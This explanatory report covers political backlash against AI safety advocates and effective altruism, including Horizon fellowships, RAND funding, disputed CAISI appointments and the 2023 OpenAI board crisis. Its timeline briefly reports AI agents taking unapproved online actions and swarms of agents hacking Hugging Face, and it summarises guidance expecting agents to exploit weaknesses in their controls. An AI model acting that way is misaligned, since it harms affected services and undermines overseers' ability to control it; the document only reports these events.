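# Political backlash against AI safety organisations and their access to government, courts and technology companies

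## What is meant by access and by backlash

AI safety organisations are non-profits, institutes and company teams whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. People from these organisations, and others who share their fears, have taken posts in governments and at AI companies and have entered court cases. Opponents say that a small movement dependent on a few rich donors has gained too much power. In September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration attacked one part of that movement, effective altruism, by name.

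Officials may be hostile to AI safety advocates because they resent the advocates' place inside institutions, or simply because they oppose the slower AI development that many of the advocates want, whoever proposes it. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of the people involved and some care with the words "access" and "backlash".

### The groups and their funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. An explainer by the news agency AFP in Hong Kong's The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by the good they do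 rather than by their overheads. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income.

AI entered this charitable programme partly through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. If trillions of people may one day live, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh a great deal of good done today. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader in The Economist reprinted by the Hindustan Times, objects that nobody can calculate this reliably because the margins of error are far larger than the answer.

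The other route ran through the rationalist community, an online circle that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), a critical essay by a blogger who has known the rationalists for nearly twenty years, dates their beginnings to the blog Overcoming Bias around 2006–07. Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and a habit of reasoning in probabilities, and Rao now calls the whole scene "the EA formation".

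KBIA's public radio guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* draws the borders differently, separating effective altruists, who mostly supply money, from "safetyists", who do the research and campaign for regulation. It lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as a safetyist and Yudkowsky as an effective altruist. The division is useful, but the groups overlap. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety.

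Effective altruism (EA) has no membership roll, so the label is a social identity that people accept or refuse, and many safety researchers refuse it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most disputed case. Karnofsky was once his roommate, is married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works at the company. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that reporters at Time found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Yet Scribner adds that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement. Critics tend to classify people by their ties, while the people themselves go by self-description, so two careful writers can count very different numbers of effective altruists in the same office.

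Some evidence suggests that the difference goes beyond branding. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act in line with human values. A companion piece, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, compares them with roughly 250 active effective altruists. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion as a moral value, while the alignment researchers scored higher on liberty, which includes resistance to government control. Both samples are small and made up of volunteers.

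Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Scribner, it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile investigation for the Stanford Review, lists other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Longview and the now defunct FTX Future Fund. Global health and development has for years received much more of the effective altruism movement's money than AI has, according to Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

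### FTX, and why the movement makes an easy target

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the public face of effective altruism. He said he went into finance to make a fortune to give away, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

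The effective altruism movement had grown steadily until the FTX scandal. A Rethink Priorities survey of members in December 2023 and January 2024 found declining satisfaction with the community. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that engagement with its programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20–25% in a year. Members never agreed on whether FTX reflected deeper problems in the philosophy or the community. When a 2024 survey asked active effective altruists this question, their answers formed an almost perfect bell curve around the middle.

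During the same years, AI became a higher priority for members of the effective altruism community. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey with about 1,850 respondents. About 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and a similar share rated global health and poverty that highly. Only AI risk and animal welfare had risen steadily in priority since the survey first included them. The most engaged members cared most about AI, which would help explain why outsiders who meet the movement through its professionals see it as an AI lobby.

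The smaller 2024 survey suggests more doubt among members. About 35% of its active effective altruists disagreed that the shift towards longtermist causes was positive, while about 30% agreed. A researcher from the larger survey replied that the community is divided rather than lukewarm, and that its most engaged members do favour AI as a cause. His reading is better supported because his samples were much larger. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a defence of the movement, Olvera (2026), a long-standing participant, writes that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone, and that the public now judges the movement by its loudest minority.

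In the 2024 survey of the EA movement, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. Men made up 68.8% of the sample and white respondents 75%, and the average age was 32.4. Forlini calls the movement "in some ways a textbook political target", easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch. The AE Studio survey of alignment researchers, by Berg and his co-authors, also included almost no conservatives, so a safety researcher who rejects the EA label gains little protection from political attack.

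These samples are self-selected and nobody knows the movement's true composition, but sampling error cannot explain a gap as wide as 70 to 4.5. A Republican administration loses very few of its own voters by attacking such a group, which makes it a convenient target. But the membership leaned left long before September 2026, so this cannot explain why the attack peaked then.

### Access, influence and three kinds of backlash

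Institutional access means a paid post, secondment, advisory role, testing right or legal standing that lets an advocate act inside an institution. An advocate has influence if the institution makes a decision it would not have made without them. For example, a specialist who joins a congressional office through the Horizon fellowship, which outside donors support, has access on joining. The specialist has influence only if the office decides something differently than it would have with someone else in the job.

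Access leaves records such as contracts, staff lists and court filings. Judging influence means estimating what would have happened without it, and critics often treat evidence of access as evidence of influence. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an attack in a conservative student magazine, objects that EA groups steer students towards jobs "in government AI watchdogs" and concludes that this undermines the world's AI safety institutions. The jobs are a form of access, but the claim that they undermine these institutions is about influence and needs its own evidence. So does the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an interest group or company has shaped rules for its own benefit.

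An advocate's influence can also work against their purpose. Effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers of AI would control it. The Economist observes that the effective altruists probably sped up AI development by adding competitors.

"Backlash" also covers several different things. One is elite backlash, which consists of hostile statements or acts by officials, executives, donors or commentators. Examples include the Defense Department's post "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a White House memo that accused the movement of preferring shrimp to families. Two news reports describe campaigns of this kind. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) covers the administration's effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) covers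 the effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". "Doomer" is an insulting term for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.

Partisan backlash is a reaction that divides along party lines. Attacks by one party's elites do not guarantee it. In the same month that Trump officials were denouncing effective altruism, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at a Washington conference with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand significant restrictions on AI development. KBIA describes their alliance as a sign of a split within Trump's coalition.

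Public backlash is a fall in support among ordinary citizens, as measured by surveys or votes. Measuring a fall requires a baseline, and one candidate is Rethink Priorities' survey of 4,890 US adults about effective altruism and related ideas, conducted between July and September 2024, well before the officials' campaign. Hostility towards safety advocates should be measured separately from hostility towards the AI industry. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a safety organisation with an interest in the result, reports that voters sided against data centres in 44 of 45 completed local and state ballot counts in November 2026. Those votes were a backlash against the industry's buildings, partly over noise and electricity bills.

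All three differ from ordinary disagreement over policy. The administration argues that the safety worldview would let China overtake the United States in AI. Someone can hold that view without caring who works where, and evidence about China can answer it. Backlash begins when critics object to the people making a proposal rather than to the proposal itself. The Economist complains that critics of AI pessimism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". Attacking people for their beliefs is still different from trying to restrict their access.

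### Four tests

The claim that access itself provoked a reaction has consequences that later events can confirm or contradict.

1. Timing: did the reaction follow the access? Hostility that was already there before advocates took their posts cannot be the result of those posts. A long delay weakens the claim, although old access may provoke people only when they discover it.
2. Stated reasons: did critics cite the access? Complaints about who holds a job, who pays the salary or who may test a model count in favour. Complaints about slowing down AI do not. Stated reasons can mislead, since a company that dislikes a bill may find it more useful to attack the funders of the bill's supporters.
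3. Dose: did the reaction grow with the access? Agencies, states or companies that took in more advocates should have seen more hostility. A rising national trend is weak evidence, because AI capabilities, accidents and press coverage rose over the same years. The movement's size is a poor substitute for a count of posts.
4. Comparison: did places with similar access but different politics react alike? If another country gave safety advocates a comparable role and nobody much minded, access alone is not enough to cause a backlash.

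The comparison is the hardest to make and probably the most informative, because it comes closest to keeping access the same while the politics vary.

### The tests applied to one week

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. His post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 100 million views. Four days later Amodei published an essay arguing for a slowdown. On 14 September President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and by the next day the Defense Department had denounced effective altruism by name.

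The access came years before the attacks, since the reported gift to OpenAI dates from 2017. The calls for a slowdown came less than a week before the attacks, so they fit the timing much better. But DataRepublican, a critic of the movement, recalls in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing accounts on X soon asked whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign. They began to trace the money behind non-profits such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and kept finding the EA label. This complicates the argument from timing, because the ties were years old but new to this audience.

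The reasons the officials gave were mostly about ideas. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the ideology behind the safety push "pretty dystopian". Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that describes a network with organised power, but he objected to the regulation it wants. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. His department had its own dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its models. No official complained in these remarks that an effective altruist held a government post.

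One week is too short to test whether backlash grows with access, although Coxon gave up his access before the backlash began. With only one country's reaction, there is also no basis for comparison. This evidence suggests that the warnings set off the attack and that the movement's ties helped critics choose their targets.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX collapses, and effective altruism's years of steady growth end. |
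| 2023–2024 | A jury convicts Bankman-Fried on seven counts; a judge sentences him to 25 years in prison. |
| February and June 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. |
| Late 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents took unapproved actions online. KBIA recounts how swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. |
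| 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic. |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes his essay calling for a slowdown. |
| 14–15 September 2026 | Trump calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Scribner reports the Defense Department's post against effective altruism. |
| 17–24 September 2026 | Gold reports on the administration's meme campaign, and Curi and Caputo on the effort by Trump's allies against Amodei. |
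| 29 October 2026 | The Stanford Review publishes the investigation by Wang. |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats do well in the US midterm elections. The Center for AI Safety considers AI's effect on the congressional vote unclear. |

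## Staffing and funding records in the US government

Critics had complained since 2023 that effective altruists held government posts, though officials did not raise this complaint in the remarks that opened the September 2026 campaign. The critics mainly targeted the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technical specialists to work in Washington, and the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the government. Both had taken money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Job notices, tax filings and officials' statements allow a rough check on how much access that money bought.

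### How a Horizon fellow reaches an office

Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes Horizon's purpose as supplying government with people who understand new technology.

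Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* offered specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank. Candidates had to apply by 28 August 2025. Those selected trained remotely and part-time from January to March 2026, so they could keep their jobs. According to Opportunity Desk (2025), the curriculum covered how the federal government works, practical skills such as memo writing, and the policy debates over AI and biosecurity. The fellows then spent a weekend in Washington, where they met dozens of people in the field.

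Matching took place in April and May. Horizon connected each fellow with possible hosts, the hosts decided whether to make an offer, and most fellows could choose among several offers. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), fellows in the 2027 cohort decide which hosts to pursue, and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico in 2023 that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices.

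Critics also suspect Horizon of choosing people who share its funder's fears. Horizon and Open Philanthropy deny screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Yet in August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's page about the programme.

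Recruitment can skew a group of fellows toward one viewpoint even if nobody screens the applicants. A job board on the effective altruism movement's main website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Still, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a person close to Horizon said that the fellows disagree widely about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI.

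Horizon pays the fellows, so the host gains an adviser without spending its own salary budget. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists pay of $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care.

Politico and the Washington Examiner name the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a non-profit pay people who work inside government. The Act deals mainly with staff exchanges between federal agencies and outside bodies such as universities and state governments. In Congress, House and Senate ethics rules matter at least as much, since each chamber sets its own terms for fellows paid by outsiders.

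Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers could gain financially. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among the duties. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for a milder measure, full disclosure of where the fellows come from.

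The host directs a fellow's daily work. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that his Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar account of its fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The offices had an interest in playing down an outsider's role. But fellows cannot introduce bills, and the host can decline to keep them, so they have access only on the host's terms.

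### How many fellows, and whose money

In autumn 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen fellows working on AI in Congress, agencies and think tanks. By early 2026 *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy. At a little over 20 placements a year, with a two-year limit, perhaps 50 fellows at most could be serving at once, some of them in think tanks rather than in government.

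In November 2025 the Washington Examiner found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. Even if all 15 congressional fellows had served at the same time, each for a different member, they would have worked in fewer than 3% of the offices of Congress's 535 voting members.

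Nobody can reliably calculate what share of the staff who work on AI are Horizon fellows. Congressional pay records list job titles rather than subjects, and omit people Congress does not pay. An aide who handles AI may also handle broadband, patents and farm policy. The problem is worse in the agencies, because thousands of engineers, lawyers and procurement officers now deal with AI in some way. Horizon fellows must be a very small share of that wider group, but they could be a much larger share of the few people who draft AI bills.

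Other programmes place similar numbers. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists placed as fellows on Capitol Hill in 2026, working on subjects that include AI and export controls. Scholarly societies place fellows in other fields. The American Political Science Association's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists health specialists on the Senate's health and finance committees and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Outside fellows are normal in Congress, and a rule as strict as Stretton's could affect many of them.

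Horizon's defenders cite TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as precedents, but Horizon funds both, which complicates the comparison. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another profile of its finances, lists $240,000 for TechCongress, $150,000 for the AAAS and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists. These make up about three-quarters of the grants Horizon has made. A critic could see the recipients as an extension of the same network, but the grants could equally reflect a wish to get more technical staff into government by any route.

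Critics disagree about how closely Horizon resembles the fellowships that technology companies fund. Stretton called its fellows staff whom the AI industry was "inserting" into Congress. He based this on Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies: its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, and a senior staff member's seat on Anthropic's board. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant supported safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, saw a closer parallel in the network that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington.

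Horizon's tax filings are another reason to be cautious about claims that one donor controls it. Grantable lists these contributions for 2022 to 2024, with shares calculated from its figures.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
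| Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Seven other donors | $0.9 million | 3% |

Good Ventures belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna, so they supplied at least 39% of the money. Another 58% came from National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund recommends a grant, but the filing names only the fund's manager. Moskovitz and Tuna may therefore have given much more than 39%, or the rest may have come from dozens of unrelated people. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon said in 2025 that it had many donors across the ideological spectrum.

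### Why a few people might matter

Supporters and critics agree that Congress has too few staff who understand AI. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally employ such experts permanently, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. In an office with no specialist, a fellow may be the only person able to tell a senator whether a proposed test of an AI model is technically possible.

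The placements were also concentrated in the offices of senators working on AI legislation, which an average across all 535 congressional offices does not show. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on Heinrich, Young and Mike Rounds for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing plan for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

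Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a charity evaluator, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship by then had remained in policy or public service. This was early evidence about people who had already chosen such careers. The Washington Examiner reports that many fellows later receive job offers from their hosts or other government offices. Once a host hires a former fellow, the government pays the salary and the outside funding is no longer visible.

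These facts make influence possible, but they could also reflect existing interest, since an office that already cares about AI is more likely to ask for an AI fellow. Many fellows may have worked around Schumer's group because Horizon found the centre of power, or only because the senators with the most AI work wanted the most help.

### RAND and the letter to NIST

RAND had ties to the movement through its leadership as well as its funding. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Before that, he had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Politico described him as a luminary of the effective altruist community. He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

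In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion article from March 2024, puts the total at $25 million. That figure may include further grants, but the article needed a correction on another point about RAND, so the two grants are firmer evidence.

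Matheny also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, in September 2023. He left at the end of that year, VentureBeat reported in January 2024. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest, that he had no financial stake, and that its rules prevent any funder from shaping its conclusions.

RAND's staff also reached Congress without holding posts there. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House, wrote a proposal for licensing advanced AI and told contacts by email that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that the draft was unfinished. The Washington Examiner later counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices, fewer than the number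 of aides Alstott said had received his proposal, so counts of fellows understate the wider network's access. RAND also had a part in Biden's executive order on AI that October. Views within RAND differed, and Marek Posard, a sociologist there, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, was preparing to run a new AI Safety Institute and considering a research partnership with RAND. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST with concerns about the planned grant. Lawmakers wanted more transparency about the links between RAND, effective altruism and the new institute.

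The letter is good evidence that access alone can cause trouble. It came within months of the RAND grants, it concerned who would receive public money, and Democrats joined in. But it asked only for open procedure, which is a mild reaction. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on staff that autumn, which suggests that its leaders did not object to every connection with the movement. A placement also guarantees little, since the fellow's presence did not stop the committee from questioning the network.

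### Three disputed appointments

#### Paul Christiano, 2024

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was the first person from the movement whose government job caused a public row. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported anger within NIST over plans to give him a senior role at the AI Safety Institute. The Daily Beast, repeating the story, called it a "mutiny". It wrote that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had fast-tracked the appointment, and that Christiano put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 50%.

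The Commerce Department announced in April 2024 that Christiano would be the institute's head of AI safety. The scale of the revolt is much less certain. The staff who complained were anonymous, and the word "mutiny" comes from an opinion writer hostile to the movement. The report is consistent with a revolt by a few angry scientists or by a large part of the agency.

If the account is right, the critics objected to Christiano's beliefs and to the speed of his hiring. Career staff were therefore complaining about access to government under a Democratic president, long before the Trump administration targeted effective altruism. They did not stop the appointment, and the institute later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models.

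#### The institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Verge reported that he moved its focus from overall safety to national security risks and to opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In explaining the change, he cited innovation and American dominance in technical standards and did not mention Christiano or effective altruism. The change therefore seems more like a policy dispute than a purge of advocates.

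By November 2026 the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to include President Trump's preferred term for AI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has lost staff, without saying how many, and that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

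AP also reports that CAISSI stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had ceased. However, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that CAISSI wrote with two federal security agencies and released on 16 October 2026. It advises developers to expect AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, to prepare ways of shutting agents down quickly, and to use independent auditors. The measures are voluntary and close to what many AI safety organisations want, although CAISSI no longer had a permanent head, from the safety movement or elsewhere, when it released them.

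#### Collin Burns, 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted less than a week. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

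An official statement is the source for Burns's selection and its reversal, but not for the reason. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his work for Anthropic. The Daily Signal describes him as still being onboarded, which may be how the personnel office would describe the same few days.

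MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* adds, again citing the Post, that the White House acted once it realised where he had worked. His LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. If that entry was already public when the department chose him, anyone could have found the tie, yet the reaction apparently came only when someone in the White House noticed it. Hostility can therefore lag behind access even when the access causes it.

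If the Post's sources were right, this was a direct attack on one person's access, five months before the public campaign against effective altruism. Burns's job at Anthropic may have disqualified him because the company had been fighting the administration for months, and the White House might have rejected any former employee, whatever their views on AI risk. None of the accounts attributes the decision to Burns's own views on AI risk or to membership of the effective altruism movement. His case is therefore better evidence of hostility to Anthropic than to safety advocates in general.

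Fall's tenure is a partial comparison because he also left quickly, but he came from government science and MITRE, a technology research non-profit, rather than from an AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his abrupt resignation on 20 July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason. Instability at CAISI was therefore not confined to people with ties to Anthropic.

### Who holds the posts in late 2026

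The people with formal authority over federal AI policy now come mostly from law, finance, business and university administration.

| Post | Holder | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the White House "Super Intelligence Force" | Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Members of the force | Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor, Emil Michael | Heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management; Pentagon under secretary for research |
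| Director of NIST and acting head of CAISSI | Arvind Raman | Former dean of engineering at Purdue University |
| Co-chair of the president's science and technology council | David Sacks | Silicon Valley investor; Trump's AI and crypto adviser until earlier in 2026 |

Trump announced Clayton's role on 4 October, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports. NIST (2026) announced Raman's confirmation as its director on 6 July. Fall resigned two weeks later, leaving Raman responsible for CAISI. None of the six came to office from an AI safety organisation. At this level, the AI safety movement had very little access left when the September campaign attacked it.

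More junior placements in government still appeared to be open. In July 2026, three months after Burns's removal, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) was still advertising 2027 placements in federal agencies and Congress, though this does not prove that agencies will accept the fellows. If the administration had objected mainly to outside-funded staff, it could have started by closing these placements, but Horizon evidently did not expect it to.

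Staffing records show little about what any of these fellows changed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip sales to China, but so do many national security hawks with no ties to effective altruism. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Horizon's files would record the same placement whether the fellow proposed the bill, improved the wording of an idea that Banks already had, or worked on something else that summer. Drafts, emails and testimony from the other aides could show which happened.

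## Posts and influence inside AI companies

Some safety advocates inside AI companies have held much greater formal powers than fellows in Congress, who can advise a senator but cannot vote. These powers included dismissing a chief executive. Other advocates had a title and a research budget that their superiors could cut.

| Position | Example | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Strategy, hiring and the release of models, subject to the board |
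| Director | Helen Toner, OpenAI, 2021–2023 | With a majority of the board, who runs the company |
| Trustee | Jason Matheny, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | With the other trustees, who fills some of the board's seats |
| Research lead | Jan Leike, OpenAI, until 2024 | How a team uses the staff and computing power that executives allot to it |
| Outside evaluator | METR's team at Anthropic, 2026 | What to examine and publish, within the terms of a contract |

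An ordinary employee has none of these powers and can only persuade colleagues, speak out or leave. Legal powers can also be weaker than they look. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker. He left the board in 2021, the same year that Helen Toner joined it. Toner was a former Open Philanthropy employee who had moved to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had served on the board of Effective Ventures, a British charity that housed several of the effective altruism movement's main organisations.

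OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial arm. Its directors had a duty to its mission, which was that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and not to investors. A majority of the six directors could remove the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

On 17 November 2023 four directors removed Altman: Toner, McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

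Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had agreed to leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined.

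Many commentators blamed effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Those who agreed could also cite a paper Toner co-wrote that October, which compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman had complained to her about it.

Later evidence supports the explanation only in part. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. OpenAI never published the full report, and it had reasons to favour this account because it had just reinstated Altman.

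Toner had no such reason, but she also put honesty first. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her complaint about honesty was therefore partly about safety, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what they are told about it.

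Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Neither Sutskever nor Murati was a known effective altruist, so much of the case against Altman came from outside the group that critics blamed.

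Sutskever's testimony also contains some of the best evidence for the critics. He said that after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He recalled her saying that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Distrust of Altman is enough to explain the vote, but beliefs about AI risk may explain why some directors would accept the loss of the company. That willingness alarmed investors most.

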